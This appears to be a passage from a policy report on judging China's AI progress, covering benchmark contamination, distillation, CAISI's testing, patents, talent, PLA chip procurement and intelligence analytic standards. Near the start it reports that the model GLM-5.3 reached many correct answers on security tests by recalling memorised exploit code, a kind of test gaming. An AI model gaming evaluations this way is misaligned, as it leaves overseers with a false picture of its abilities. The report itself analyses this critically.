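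Test questions can also leak into training data, and a model that has seen the answers will score too high. DeepSeek's V4 Pro trailed GPT-5.5 by 7 points on SWE-Bench Verified, a public set of software problems, but by 34 on PortBench, which is private. DeepSeek may have trained on the public problems, but this is less likely because OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini scored 73 percent on SWE-Bench Verified and 41 percent on PortBench, close to V4 Pro's 74 and 44. Either both companies trained on the public problems, or PortBench is better at separating strong models from weaker ones.

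The evidence of memorisation is stronger for GLM-5.3. The security company Irregular found that code the model remembered contributed to about 80 percent of the successful runs it examined (Pogorelec, 2026, *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*). Remembered attack code is still dangerous to anyone who hasn't fixed the flaw it exploits, but success with it is weak evidence that the model can attack a flaw nobody has published. ExploitBench has the same weakness, because the flaws it tests are public.

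Scores also depend on how much effort the tester makes to find the right prompt, budget and tools, and developers know their own models best. CAISI used a special prompt from Z.ai for its mathematics tests of GLM-5.2, and scores were 5 to 10 percent lower without it. UK AISI made no special effort to bring out the full abilities of open-weight models and thinks it slightly underestimated them. CAISI switched off the outer layer of safeguards on American models, which could otherwise have refused cyber tasks and scored lower. Results from the same agency also vary between setups. GLM-5.2 scored 21 percent on ExploitBench in CAISI's own report and 24 percent in the joint report two weeks later.

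All these figures compare release dates, so they leave out unreleased models on both sides. If an American company had a model as good as GPT-5.2 running internally before December 2025, GLM-5.2's true lag was more than six months. A Chinese company could also have finished its model some time before publishing it, which would shorten the lag.

The House Homeland Security Committee cites reports that Beijing has considered restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models. If Beijing restricted access, CAISI would be testing China's second-best models, and the measured lag would grow even if China's ability had not changed.

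### Distillation and what a lag can prove

Even an accurate estimate of the lag doesn't show how well Chinese companies could do on their own, because many of them use distillation. To do this, a developer sends a stronger model a very large number of prompts and trains its own model on the answers and, where available, the reasoning behind them. Google researchers developed the original technique in 2015 for image and speech recognition. The policy researcher Helen Toner (2026) told a Senate committee that companies now often use distillation to create synthetic training data, since finding data that improves a model is a major part of building one.

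The most detailed official account of distillation is a joint warning that the NSA, CISA and FBI issued in September 2026, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*. The agencies wrote that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai had extracted billions of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) from American models since at least late 2024. They described distillation as the core of the companies' development rather than a supplement to it, and judged that the Chinese government was likely aware of the campaigns.

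American companies don't sell access to their models in China, so the developers used resellers known as "transfer stations" and shared premium subscriptions. The agencies wrote that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. By mid-2026 Z.ai had taken billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.8, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026).

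Some of the dates in the warning are inconsistent. The agencies wrote that DeepSeek used models including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, about seven months before GPT-5 came out and eight months before Sonnet 4.5. The agencies may have meant later versions of R1 and V3 and given the wrong dates, but the error is a reason to treat the details with caution. Several leading Chinese labs deny that distillation explains their progress, according to Tom's Hardware.

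The main unknown is how much ability distillation passes from one model to the other. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* raises distillation as a possible reason for the model's failure on the hardest exploits. A model that imitates good answers might do well on familiar problems and badly on long ones where it has to work out its own approach. But a model that is simply weaker would show the same pattern, since the gaps between models are largest on the hardest tasks.

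GLM-5.3 is no easier to interpret. Z.ai attributes every gain over GLM-5.2 to post-training, in which developers use examples and practice tasks to improve a model that has already learned from a large body of text. Distilled data and a company's own training on problems with checkable answers are both useful at this stage, and a test of the finished model can't separate their effects.

How governments should use the estimated lag depends on how much Chinese developers rely on American models. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has argued, in a passage that Qian quotes, that Chinese projects will pull ahead if American companies slow down by more than their lead. This argument assumes that Chinese developers would keep progressing at the same speed. If they depend on American models for much of their training data, an American slowdown would also slow them, and they would find it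 much harder to overtake than to follow. If distillation is only a convenience, the lag is a better guide to how long the United States could pause without losing its lead.

American companies are now trying to block distillation. The agencies advised them to look for accounts that run around the clock, and to give suspected copiers subtly worse answers or a weaker model without telling them. Anthropic strengthened its defences in October 2026. If Chinese models then fell further behind, it would suggest that they had relied on American outputs.

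Tom's Hardware reported in late November that the gap could grow to about nine months. But new limits on Chinese access to rented computing power took effect around the same time, and Artificial Analysis had changed its index in ways that hurt Chinese models, so any growth could have several causes.

### Delayed and missing results

CAISI's published tests are a small and irregular sample of what the government knows. CAISI released five reports on Chinese models between January 2025 and August 2026, according to Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, and published its assessment of GLM-5.3 in September. The reports cover models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai. CAISI has not published a report on any model from Alibaba, which announced its most powerful Qwen model in July 2026.

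The delays began early. According to a Just Security article by a former head of AI diplomacy at the State Department, CAISI tested DeepSeek's R1 within a week of its release in January 2025. The government then held the results for months because the Commerce Department's leaders couldn't decide what to do with them. This is one former official's account, but it is consistent with the date NIST published CAISI's first evaluation of DeepSeek's models, 30 September 2025.

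According to unnamed sources cited by the Wall Street Journal, a wider pause came in June 2026, when administration officials told CAISI to suspend its public reports while the government carried out a new executive order on AI. Gizmodo's summary of the story, *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, names the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, as one of those officials. The executive order, which President Trump signed on 2 June, told the Treasury, the NSA and CISA to set up a classified process for testing the cyber abilities of advanced models. The NSA's director decides when to share the results with developers and researchers.

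Asked about the pause, White House spokeswoman Liz Huston told the Journal that Trump's AI agenda was "a whole-of-government effort, with numerous agencies contributing to its success". She did not confirm or explain the instruction.

The objections came from both parties. On 30 June the Republican senator Ted Budd asked the White House to let CAISI publish as much of its research as possible, according to *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026). He argued that its reports had warned American businesses about security flaws in DeepSeek's models. CAISI published again within weeks, releasing the GLM-5.2 assessment, dated 8 July, on 17 July and the joint test of Kimi K3 six days later. The pause in publishing results on Chinese models was therefore short, at least for the results the government was willing to release.

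CAISI's later reports also cover less. Its 2025 evaluation found that DeepSeek's models repeated false or misleading claims favoured by the Chinese Communist Party four times as often as American models did. The GLM-5.2 report has no section on such claims. In a letter of 13 August, Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House Select Committee on the CCP, asked Commerce Secretary Lutnick why CAISI had been blocked from publishing and whether it would test for propaganda in future (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026). Under the administration's 2025 AI plan, CAISI was to research the subject and publish "as appropriate". Khanna asked for a reply by 1 September, and none is on the public record.

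Leadership changes at CAISI may have contributed to the uneven record. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the White House removed CAISI's new head, former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, in April after four days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. In May, the Commerce Department also removed a section of a web page about CAISI's testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and Elon Musk's company xAI, without giving a reason.

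## Publications, patents, people, money and military records

Tests cover only the models that developers release, so governments and outside analysts also look for indirect signs of a rival's progress. They count its papers, patents, researchers and spending, and study what its armed forces publish and buy. Much of this evidence is public, but analysts often draw contradictory conclusions from it because they choose to count different things.

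The table compares China and the United States on six common measures. The first five come from *Research and Development* (2026), a chapter of Stanford HAI's yearly AI Index, and the last from *Stanford AI Index 2026*, daily.dev's short summary of the whole Index.

| Measure | China | United States | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI papers, 2024 | 17.8% | 7.3% | China |
| 100 most-cited AI papers, 2024 | 41 | 46 | United States |
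| AI patents granted, 2024 | 74.2% | 12.1% | China |
| Citations of AI patents granted 2010–2024 | 29.8% | 51.9% | United States |
| Notable AI models, 2025 | 30 | 50 | United States |
| Private investment in AI companies | $12.4 billion | $285.9 billion | United States |

### Papers

Stanford HAI counted about 258,000 AI papers for 2024. It used OpenAlex, a free database of scholarly work, and software that identifies AI papers by their titles and abstracts. The count covers papers in English, and a paper counts once for every country where one of its authors works.

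By this count, China published more than twice as many papers as the United States. The United States had 46 of the year's 100 most-cited papers and China had 41, compared with 64 and 33 in 2021.

Even that narrow lead depends on how one counts Hong Kong's papers. Stanford HAI lists Hong Kong separately, with 15 of the top 100 papers, and counts a paper with authors in both Hong Kong and mainland China under both. If at least six of the 15 had no mainland author, China and Hong Kong together were ahead of the United States.

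The count of all papers has a bigger gap. Stanford HAI couldn't assign a country to 39 percent of the 2024 papers, usually because the author's institution was missing, and it thinks this share jumped because the database's records changed. The American share fell by three percentage points that year. China's fell too, from the 23.2 percent reported for 2023 in the previous edition of the Index. Chinese researchers are very unlikely to have written almost a fifth fewer AI papers in a year when the world total grew by 6 percent, so most of the fall is probably due to missing institution data.

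Paper counts are a reasonable guide to the size of a country's universities and to how many trained people it will have some years later, but a poor guide to who will build the next leading model. Companies made 87 of the 95 notable models of 2025, but they wrote six of the 100 most-cited papers of 2024, down from 19 in 2022.

### Patents

China received about 98,000 of the 131,000 AI patents granted worldwide in 2024, and the United States received about 16,000. Stanford HAI took these figures from PATSTAT, the European Patent Office's database. Countries have different rules for what they will patent, so a grant in one isn't equivalent to a grant in another.

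The ranking reverses when patents are compared by citations from later patents, which analysts take as a sign that an invention was useful. American patents received 52 percent of these citations and Chinese patents 30 percent. About 44 percent of Chinese AI patents have never been cited, compared with 19 percent of American ones.

Some of the American advantage in citations probably exists because American patents have had longer to collect them. The figures cover patents from 2010 onwards, and the American share of grants peaked at 43 percent in 2015. Inventors everywhere also mostly cite patents from their own country. Stanford HAI found that American filings often cite Chinese patents, while Chinese filings cite American ones much less, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that Chinese patents are mostly worthless.

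Patents show which companies expect to sell something and where they want legal protection. They are weak evidence about language models, because a developer can keep its training methods secret more easily than it can enforce a patent on them.

### People

Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026) states that the United States has by far the most AI researchers and developers of any country. The claim is based on data from the company Zeki, which counted 220,520 in the United States in 2025. But Zeki doesn't track talent in China, so its data can't show whether the United States has more researchers than China. Zeki also found that the number moving to the United States has dropped by 89 percent since 2017.

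MacroPolo, a think tank that belonged to the Paulson Institute in Chicago, published the *Global AI Talent Tracker*. It used researchers with papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, as a sample of the world's top AI researchers, and recorded where each had earned a first degree and where each worked at the time.

| Top researchers at NeurIPS | China, 2019 | China, 2022 | United States, 2019 | United States, 2022 |
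|---|---|---|---|---|
| Took first degree there | 29% | 47% | 20% | 18% |
| Worked there | 11% | 28% | 59% | 42% |

China was the largest source of these researchers and the United States the largest employer. Both facts matter to an estimate, because a researcher trained in Beijing and working in California adds to American capability for as long as she stays. The Carnegie Endowment found in 2025 that, of 100 leading Chinese researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did.

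China's next models probably depend more on graduates trained at home than on researchers returning from America. Researchers at the Hoover Institution studied the people behind DeepSeek's papers and found that more than half had never studied or worked outside China. An analyst who tracked only returning researchers would have missed most of that team.

### Money

Investors put 23 times as much money into private AI companies in the United States as in China. This comparison leaves out most government spending and what large listed companies spend from their own profits, which together make up most of China's total. In February 2025, Alibaba alone promised to spend about $53 billion on AI and cloud infrastructure over three years. That is nearly $18 billion a year, more than the $12.4 billion in the table for China.

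The gap in capital spending is much smaller. In 2025 Bank of America forecast that China would invest $84 billion to $98 billion in AI that year, more than half of it from government. Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta spent roughly $400 billion that year on capital projects of all kinds, or four to five times as much. Even this comparison is not like for like, since the American figure includes Amazon's warehouses and leaves out the other American companies.

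Capital spending has the clearest link to computing power of all the indirect indicators, because money spent on data centres becomes working chips within a year or two. But a Chinese company that pays extra for smuggled chips gets less computing power for its money than an American company does, though building on cheap land with cheap electricity offsets some of the difference. An analyst who converts spending into chips has to guess the size of both effects.

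### Military writing and contracts

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) has done much of the public work on how China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) buys AI. *Harnessed Lightning* (2021), by Ryan Fedasiuk, Jennifer Melot and Ben Murphy, searched more than 66,000 procurement records that military units and state defence companies had published in 2020, and found 343 contracts for AI equipment. The buyers wanted AI to analyse intelligence, predict when machines would need repair, wage information warfare, steer drones and recognise targets. The paper estimated that the PLA was spending more than $1.6 billion a year on AI. The Pentagon asked Congress for $1.8 billion for AI in its 2025 budget, so the two militaries were probably spending similar amounts, though neither figure includes secret programmes.

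Only 22 of the 273 suppliers in the CSET study were on American export control or sanctions lists. Many were young private companies that Washington had no reason to watch. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (2025), by Cole McFaul, Sam Bresnick and Daniel Chou, examined 2,857 contract awards from 2023 and 2024 and found that the old state defence groups still led, but that universities and newer companies won a good deal of the work.

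Military journals give a less confident picture than the contracts do. *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (Bresnick, 2024) reviews dozens of Chinese articles on AI and war, in which officers and defence scholars worried that the PLA lacked good data, reliable networks and sensors, and ways to test whether AI systems could be trusted. The articles are useful evidence because the officers and scholars were writing for one another. But they also had something to gain, since an officer who wants money for a new network has reason to describe the present one as bad.

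A single procurement record can identify a chip's buyer, seller and price. AsiaOne's *Military-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show* (2026), which carries a Reuters investigation, reports that Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an bought two Nvidia H200 chips for 874,700 yuan in October 2026. The university does research on military aircraft and missiles and has been on the Entity List since 2001. The purchase record names the seller, a little-known company in the same province, but not where the chips came from.

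The price was about $66,000 a chip, well above the $40,000 or so that Epoch AI gives for Nvidia's far better B300. If the contract was for the chips alone, the university paid a large premium because they were scarce, but the price may include a server. In January its cybersecurity school had rented at least 16 H200s for seven months, under two contracts that together cost almost the same as the two chips. A count of purchased chips would therefore miss most of the computing power this university paid for.

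The buyer's identity is also weak evidence of military use. The two H200s went to the management school, and another institute rented at least 24 older Nvidia chips to simulate structures and fluid flow. The cybersecurity school's contracts, which were for training AI models, are more worrying.

Totals depend heavily on which records the investigator searches. The C4ADS contract review found only 56 restricted chips, while a Reuters review found more than $3 billion of Chinese computing projects that use restricted Nvidia chips, according to AsiaOne's *China seeks advanced Nvidia chips for AI weapons despite US curbs* (2026). Most of these records contain no information about the military, and the military's most sensitive contracts never appear in public.

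### What the Pentagon and the Commission conclude

The Pentagon's December 2025 report lists the military uses of AI in which China invested during 2024: unmanned systems, intelligence collection and analysis, decision support, cyber operations and information campaigns (DefenseScoop, 2025). The list closely matches what CSET found in contracts from 2020. This shows that the PLA's interests have been steady, but not how many such systems it has or how well they work. RAND (2026) places the effort within the PLA's goal of matching or surpassing the American military by mid-century.

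Congress created the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission in 2000 to report on the security effects of trade with China. Its *2026 Annual Report to Congress*, published on 18 November, concludes that the PLA is trying to get Nvidia's best chips for "intelligentised warfare", the PLA's term for putting AI into weapons, command, targeting and logistics. According to the Commission, Chinese chips still lag behind those of Nvidia and AMD, and the gap in computing power "is substantial, largely due to U.S. export controls" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *US report*).

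In procurement records from 2019 to 2025, PLA-linked units asked for A100, H100, H800 and H200 chips for work on cybersecurity, nuclear simulation and AI, according to the Taiwanese news site Newtalk. An earlier CSET study, *Silicon Twist* (2022), similarly found that American companies had designed nearly all of the 97 AI chips that the researchers could identify in PLA purchases.

The procurement records are good evidence that military buyers prefer Nvidia chips. They are weaker evidence that the PLA lacks computing power, because a unit that gets enough Huawei chips through a state supplier may never publish a request. Buyers may also prefer Nvidia because their researchers already know how to use its software. The records are not enough to support the Commission's judgement that export controls caused the gap, because that depends on how many chips China would have bought without the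 controls.

### Does it matter who invents the technology?

Most of these indicators measure invention. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that invention is the wrong thing to watch. Technologies such as electricity and computers raise productivity in almost every industry, but only after companies have spent decades reorganising their work around them. The country that spreads the technology fastest therefore gains most, and fast spread depends on having many ordinary engineers and close links between universities and industry.

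Ding draws on history. Germany led the world in chemistry in the late nineteenth century, but the United States spread machine tools through its factories more widely and became the leading economy. In the 1980s Japan seemed about to overtake the United States because it dominated consumer electronics and memory chips, but American businesses adopted computers more widely. In an article on what he calls China's diffusion deficit, Ding split the measures in an international innovation ranking into those for inventing technology and those for spreading it. China's average rank was about 14th for inventing and about 47th for spreading. If he is right, papers and patents make China look stronger than it is.

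Some of the newer indicators fit his argument. The large share of Chinese patents that nobody cites suggests that many inventions are not widely taken up. Microsoft estimated that about 28 percent of working-age people in the United States and about 16 percent in China used generative AI in the second half of 2025.

Some estimates of AI use disagree. China's official internet survey counted 515 million users of generative AI in June 2025, or 36.5 percent of the population. Microsoft's lower estimate is probably too low because the company sees little of what happens inside Chinese apps, while the survey may count people who tried a chatbot once. These two figures don't show whether China is ahead of the United States in everyday use of AI or well behind it.

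Factories are the strongest evidence against a general Chinese deficit. Stanford HAI's *2026 AI Index Report* (2026) ranks China first in installations of industrial robots. China mostly didn't invent the technology, but it installed about 295,000 robots in 2024, compared with about 34,000 in the United States, according to the International Federation of Robotics. China has far more factory workers, but it still had about 1.6 times as many robots per factory worker as the United States in 2023.

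*Two Loops* (2026), by staff of the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, argues that using AI in factories produces industrial data that rivals can't buy, and that open models reduce the computing power needed to use AI this way. Export controls on training chips might then not stop China from gaining an advantage in manufacturing. This is plausible, but nobody has published a measure of how much the factory data improve the models.

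Chinese models are also spreading in the United States. The House Homeland Security Committee found in its November report, written with the Select Committee on the CCP, that American businesses already use Chinese open-weight models widely, mainly because they are cheap, easy to adapt and nearly as good as the best models. The committees treat this as a danger, and much of the use is hard to track. By Ding's reasoning, it also benefits the United States, because American companies that work better with Chinese models add to American productivity.

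His theory is about economic power over decades. It is much less useful for judging whether a rival will have a dangerous cyber model next year, because a single laboratory can build one even if the rest of the country does not use AI. The capability lag and the rival's stock of chips are better evidence of that than any measure of adoption.

### Shrinking evidence

China has made this kind of research harder. In the spring of 2023 the Wall Street Journal reported that the authorities had restricted or cut off foreign access to databases of company registrations, patents, procurement documents, academic journals and official yearbooks. CNKI, the country's main academic database, told foreign universities that from that April they would lose access to parts of its collection, including theses and conference papers. According to the Journal, American think tank reports that drew on such sources,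 including CSET's, helped prompt the restrictions.

The studies that showed Washington how the PLA buys AI also alerted Beijing to what its public records revealed. Analysts still find procurement records, as the Reuters and CSET work shows, but they can no longer assume that these are a steady share of the total. If they found half as many military AI contracts on public sites next year, the PLA might be buying less, publishing less, or blocking more foreign visitors.

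American companies have become more secretive too. Developers released 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 without their training code, according to Stanford HAI. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic no longer disclose the parameter counts or training times of their most resource-intensive models. Stanford HAI can still compare the computing power that went into American and Chinese models, but it warns that it can't confirm the recent American figures. Chinese officials estimating the American lead presumably have the same problem.

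The count of notable models is provisional. Epoch AI compiles it by hand and adds models from past years as it finds them. Stanford HAI's printed chapter gives 50 American and 30 Chinese models for 2025, while the chapter's web page gives 59 and 35. The ratio hardly changed, but anyone who compared the two editions without realizing the count had been revised would think that both countries had sped up.

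Rewards for publishing can distort the publication record. Chinese universities used to pay researchers cash for papers in international journals, until the government told them to stop in 2020. Some researchers bought fake papers from companies that write them. In 2023 the publisher Hindawi retracted more than 9,600 papers, and the journal Nature found that about 8,200 of them had an author in China. These retractions barely change the total number of Chinese papers, but they include only the fakes that somebody caught.

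Chinese local governments also paid companies and universities for each patent they obtained. In 2021 the national patent office told local governments to phase out these payments by 2025. Some of the 98,000 Chinese AI patents of 2024 probably exist because of the subsidies. If the number falls in the next few years, the end of the payments will be a more likely cause than a decline in Chinese research.

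## How evidence becomes an official judgement

Government analysts use the same patent counts, customs records and teardowns as outsiders, plus secret reports. They turn this evidence into a written judgement, other agencies review it, and someone then briefs policymakers. The account gets shorter at every step, and doubts can easily be left out.

### From a source to a public statement

American agencies divide collection mostly by method. The CIA recruits human sources, the NSA intercepts communications, and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency studies satellite pictures. Several agencies also collect open sources such as company filings. For an estimate of Huawei's output, a human source might be an engineer who knows SMIC's yield, and an intercept might be a supplier's message about an order for memory. The government hasn't disclosed whether it has such a source or intercept.

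An analyst compares these reports and does much the same arithmetic as Epoch AI, with different inputs. The engineer may know the yield for only one month or one chip, so the analyst has to estimate the rest. Colleagues check the draft, and other agencies that follow the subject comment on it. The National Intelligence Council manages the drafting of a National Intelligence Estimate, the most formal kind of judgement, and the heads of the agencies approve the text.

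Agencies often disagree, and a good report makes that clear. If one agency thinks Huawei will make 200,000 chips and another thinks 800,000, a compromise of 500,000 would give readers a number that neither agency believes.

The president receives the result in papers and briefings. Any public statement comes last, after officials have removed whatever could expose a source. Kessler gave the 200,000 figure in a spoken answer at a budget hearing, and outsiders don't know whether it was based on a written judgement.

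### Directive 203

Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards*, contains the agencies' common rules for written analysis. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) issued the present version in 2015 and has amended it since. The directive gives analysts two sets of terms for probability, with a percentage range for each term.

| Probability | First set of words | Second set of words |
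|---|---|---|
| 1–5% | Almost no chance | Remote |
| 5–20% | Very unlikely | Highly improbable |
| 20–45% | Unlikely | Improbable |
| 45–55% | Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds |
| 55–80% | Likely | Probable |
| 80–95% | Very likely | Highly probable |
| 95–99% | Almost certain | Nearly certain |

A confidence level describes how good the evidence and reasoning are, not how likely the event is. An analyst can have high confidence that a fair coin has an even chance of landing heads. She can also think it likely that SMIC's yield is above 30 percent but have low confidence in that judgement, because her only evidence is one untested source. To avoid confusion, analysts must not put a confidence level and a probability in the same sentence. The directive doesn't define the levels, which are usually high, moderate and low.

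The distinction matters for Moolenaar's proposal to base chip sale limits on an assessment made with medium or high confidence. Such an assessment could rest on good evidence and still leave a large chance that China's real output was higher.

Dhami (2018), a psychologist who studies intelligence analysis, says most people prefer to express uncertainty in words. She warns that misunderstandings can build up when agencies rely on one another's reports. Suppose a judgement about Huawei is true only if three findings all hold, and each is "likely", meaning it has a 55 to 80 percent chance of being true. If the findings are independent, the chance that all three hold is between 17 and 51 percent. A reader who sees "likely" three times could believe that the conclusion is likely too, when it may be very unlikely.

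The directive also requires analysts to:

- describe their sources, including possible denial and deception;
- separate information from assumptions;
- consider other explanations;
- explain any change from an earlier judgement;
- tell readers about significant disagreements between agencies.

Analysts are also not supposed to avoid a hard judgement for fear of being wrong. The AI passage in the March 2026 threat assessment falls well short of this standard because it lacks numbers and probabilities. But agencies are allowed to adapt the rules to each product, so they have some latitude in a short public summary.

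### The 200,000 figure rewritten

Directive 203 doesn't bind BIS, which isn't an intelligence agency, so Kessler had no duty to follow it. If an analyst had written up his figure of "at or below 200,000" under its rules, the result might have looked like this:

> Huawei will probably finish no more than 200,000 Ascend chips with SMIC-made dies in 2025. Its total output, including chips with stockpiled TSMC dies, will very likely exceed 200,000. Analysts have moderate confidence in these judgements. They have good information on SMIC's tools, one recent report on its yield, and little information on how it divides its wafers between phone processors and Ascend chips. They assume SMIC will keep using most of its 7 nm lines for phone processors. If Huawei cut phone production this summer, Ascend output could rise sharply in 2026. One agency believes SMIC can already make far more dies and that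 a memory shortage is limiting Huawei's output.

The evidence and the dissenting agency are invented. I assumed the figure left out TSMC's dies, which is the most plausible reading. If Kessler meant something else, the first sentence would have to change.

The word "probably" in the longer version would have told readers that there was a 20 to 45 percent chance that even the SMIC-only total would pass 200,000, which Kessler's ceiling didn't convey. The sentence about TSMC dies would have removed much of the apparent conflict with outside estimates. Six months later, when officials reportedly believed Huawei could make a few million chips, analysts following the directive would have had to explain what had changed.

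### What the law requires

Congress requires the yearly threat assessment and the Pentagon's yearly report on China's military, both of which cover AI in general terms. The latest intelligence authorization act, which funds and directs the agencies, became law in December 2025 as part of the U.S. Congress' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025). It requires a National Intelligence Estimate on China's progress in biotechnology within a year. The Director of National Intelligence may add other technologies he considers related, but the act doesn't require an estimate on AI or chips.

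| Measure | Status | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Section 6708 | Law | National Intelligence Estimate on Chinese biotechnology, due in December 2026 |
| Section 6623 | Law | Strategy for collecting intelligence on critical technologies and sharing it with other departments, including those that handle export controls |
| Section 6706 | Law | Yearly list, for three years, of Chinese companies and institutes that support the PLA |
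| Section 6707 | Law | One manager for all intelligence collection on China, until the end of 2030 |
| S. 4615, section 709 | Senate bill | Intelligence report at least 90 days before an AI export licence |
| H.R. 5287 | House bill | Yearly report, for five years, on China's chipmaking |

The public text doesn't list all of the agencies' duties. The act has a classified schedule of spending, and according to the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Joint Explanatory Statement to Accompany the Intelligence Authorization Act*, the executive branch must also comply with directions in the committee's separate report. A secret requirement to estimate Chinese chip output could therefore exist.

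In August 2026 the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence wrote that it was "unaware of any formal mechanism" to get a full national security assessment to the president and Congress before a major AI export. The White House could therefore approve the H200 sales without such an assessment. Under S. 4615, the National Intelligence Council would have to report on the recipient country's export controls, its dealings with China, the likely uses of the technology and the consequences if it spread further. The list doesn't include the number of chips the recipient can make itself, which was central to the H200 argument. The bill would also write Directive 203 into law, so a future director couldn't weaken it alone.

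The House bill comes closest to requiring a chip estimate. According to Congress Docket's *Annual report on advanced semiconductor manufacturing capabilities of China*, the bill would require a report that assesses China's progress in chipmaking and AI chips year by year and includes policy recommendations. Combining the two makes it easier for a preferred policy to influence the estimate.

Another proposal would expand the Pentagon's China report to include an assessment of progress toward artificial general intelligence, which usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual work. Agencies would first have to agree on how to measure that progress. The proposal appears in With Honor's *FY27 NDAA Initial Submissions Senate* (2026), a list from a group that supports veterans in Congress.

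### Denial and deception

China can gain if Huawei looks weak, because Washington then has less reason to tighten controls. It can also gain if Huawei looks strong, because the controls seem futile and Chinese customers are more willing to buy its chips. In 2025 Huawei's chief executive played down its chips, and later that year the company published an ambitious roadmap. Both messages may have been sincere, so an analyst can't simply assume the opposite of whatever Huawei announces.

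Analysts can instead ask how likely they would be to see the same evidence if the rival were strong and if it were weak:

**new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if strong ÷ chance of the evidence if weak)**

Suppose an analyst gives even odds that SMIC can mass-produce AI dies on its N+3 process. Huawei then announces new chips that depend on it. Huawei might make this announcement 90 percent of the time if SMIC's yields were good, and 60 percent of the time if they were bad, because it would still need to keep its customers. The odds rise to 1.5 to 1, or a 60 percent chance. If a laboratory then found N+3 dies in AI chips from many different buyers, which might be nine times as likely with good yields, the chance would rise to 93 percent. SMIC keeps its yields secret whether they are good or bad, so its silence should hardly change the odds.

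The most useful evidence is hard to fake. Huawei can publish any roadmap, but it can't sell millions of phones with processors that SMIC is unable to make. Huawei can still mislead outsiders by choosing what they see, for example by sending its best chips to the customers most likely to pass one to a laboratory.

Concealment mostly makes estimates less certain. Disguised customer names and closed databases leave gaps, and an honest analyst accounts for them by giving a wider range. Deception is more dangerous because false signals can make a wrong estimate look well supported.

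The United States may be using deception too. IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Reportedly Created Secret Tech Sabotage Unit in April* (2026) summarises a Politico report on an office that develops ways to disrupt foreign weapons programmes, including tricking rivals into installing faulty parts. A Pentagon spokesman called the claims "simply not true". If such an operation reached a Chinese factory, American analysts who didn't know about it could mistake the damage for poor Chinese engineering.

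### Assuming the rival works as we do

Intelligence officers call the error of assuming a rival thinks as they do mirror-imaging. An American analyst might dismiss a process with a 20 percent yield because no commercial chipmaker would run it for long. SMIC can keep such a line running if the state covers the losses and the customer has no other supplier. Outside analysts made a related mistake when they expected a lack of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to hold Huawei back, but the company designed a chip around slower memory.

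Mirror-imaging can also affect the choice of what to measure. JPMorganChase describes Washington as betting on the most advanced models and Beijing on cheap ones that spread through the economy. Capability lag measures China's progress toward the American goal, so an analyst who relied on it alone could miss China's success at getting cheap models widely used.

### Companies and scarce expertise

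Governments depend on companies because companies own much of the evidence. Toolmakers know how many scanners they sold, and AI developers can see who is sending millions of prompts to their models. The agencies' September 2026 warning about distillation probably relied heavily on American developers' records. Those developers compete with the Chinese firms the agencies accused. Under Directive 203, analysts should describe this competitive motive alongside the evidence.

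The Senate committee wants this exchange to grow. Its August report directs the FBI and the National Counterintelligence and Security Center to brief AI companies on threats and to invite them to report foreign attempts to copy their models. This would give the agencies better evidence, but it would also make them rely more on firms that benefit from restrictions on their competitors.

An agency needs people who understand a company's figures to challenge them. JPMorganChase notes that judging the competition takes expertise in fields as different as chipmaking and power generation. Even specialists have confused dies with finished chips or memory stacks, which can make an estimate several times too high or too low.

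The public doesn't know how many government analysts have this knowledge. The December 2025 act requires an exact count of the people in each agency who work on biotechnology threats, and a plan to hire more, but has no similar requirement for chips. S. 4615 would create a fellowship for intelligence employees to work at technology companies and then return. That would help with the shortage, though a fellow may come back with the company's view of the market as well as its technical knowledge.

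### Officials who want a particular answer

A 2004 law requires ODNI to make someone responsible for keeping finished intelligence independent of political considerations. On 13 May 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then the Director of National Intelligence, removed the acting chairman of the National Intelligence Council, Mike Collins, and his deputy, Maria Langan-Riekhof. Her office said they opposed President Trump and that she was ending the "politicization of the intelligence community", but gave no examples (Klepper, *Gabbard fires 2 top intelligence officials, changes who preps Trump's daily brief*, 2025). Officials also cited whistleblower complaints that Collins had deliberately undermined Trump's agenda (Colorado Politics, *Gabbard purges 'Biden holdovers' on National Intelligence Council*, 2025).

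A week earlier, the government had released a council memo that found no coordination between Venezuela's government and the Tren de Aragua gang. The administration had cited such coordination to justify deportations. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, said that without evidence for the dismissals, analysts could only conclude that their jobs depended on agreeing with the president.

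The timing doesn't prove that the memo caused the dismissals, and the dispute had nothing to do with chips, so any effect on chip estimates would be indirect. An analyst who believes an unwelcome finding could get her fired may soften it without anyone asking her to, and such a change leaves no trace. The council also lost one of the intelligence service's top authorities on East Asia. Gabbard moved the council and the staff of the President's Daily Brief from CIA buildings to her own office, which gave her more direct control over the brief.

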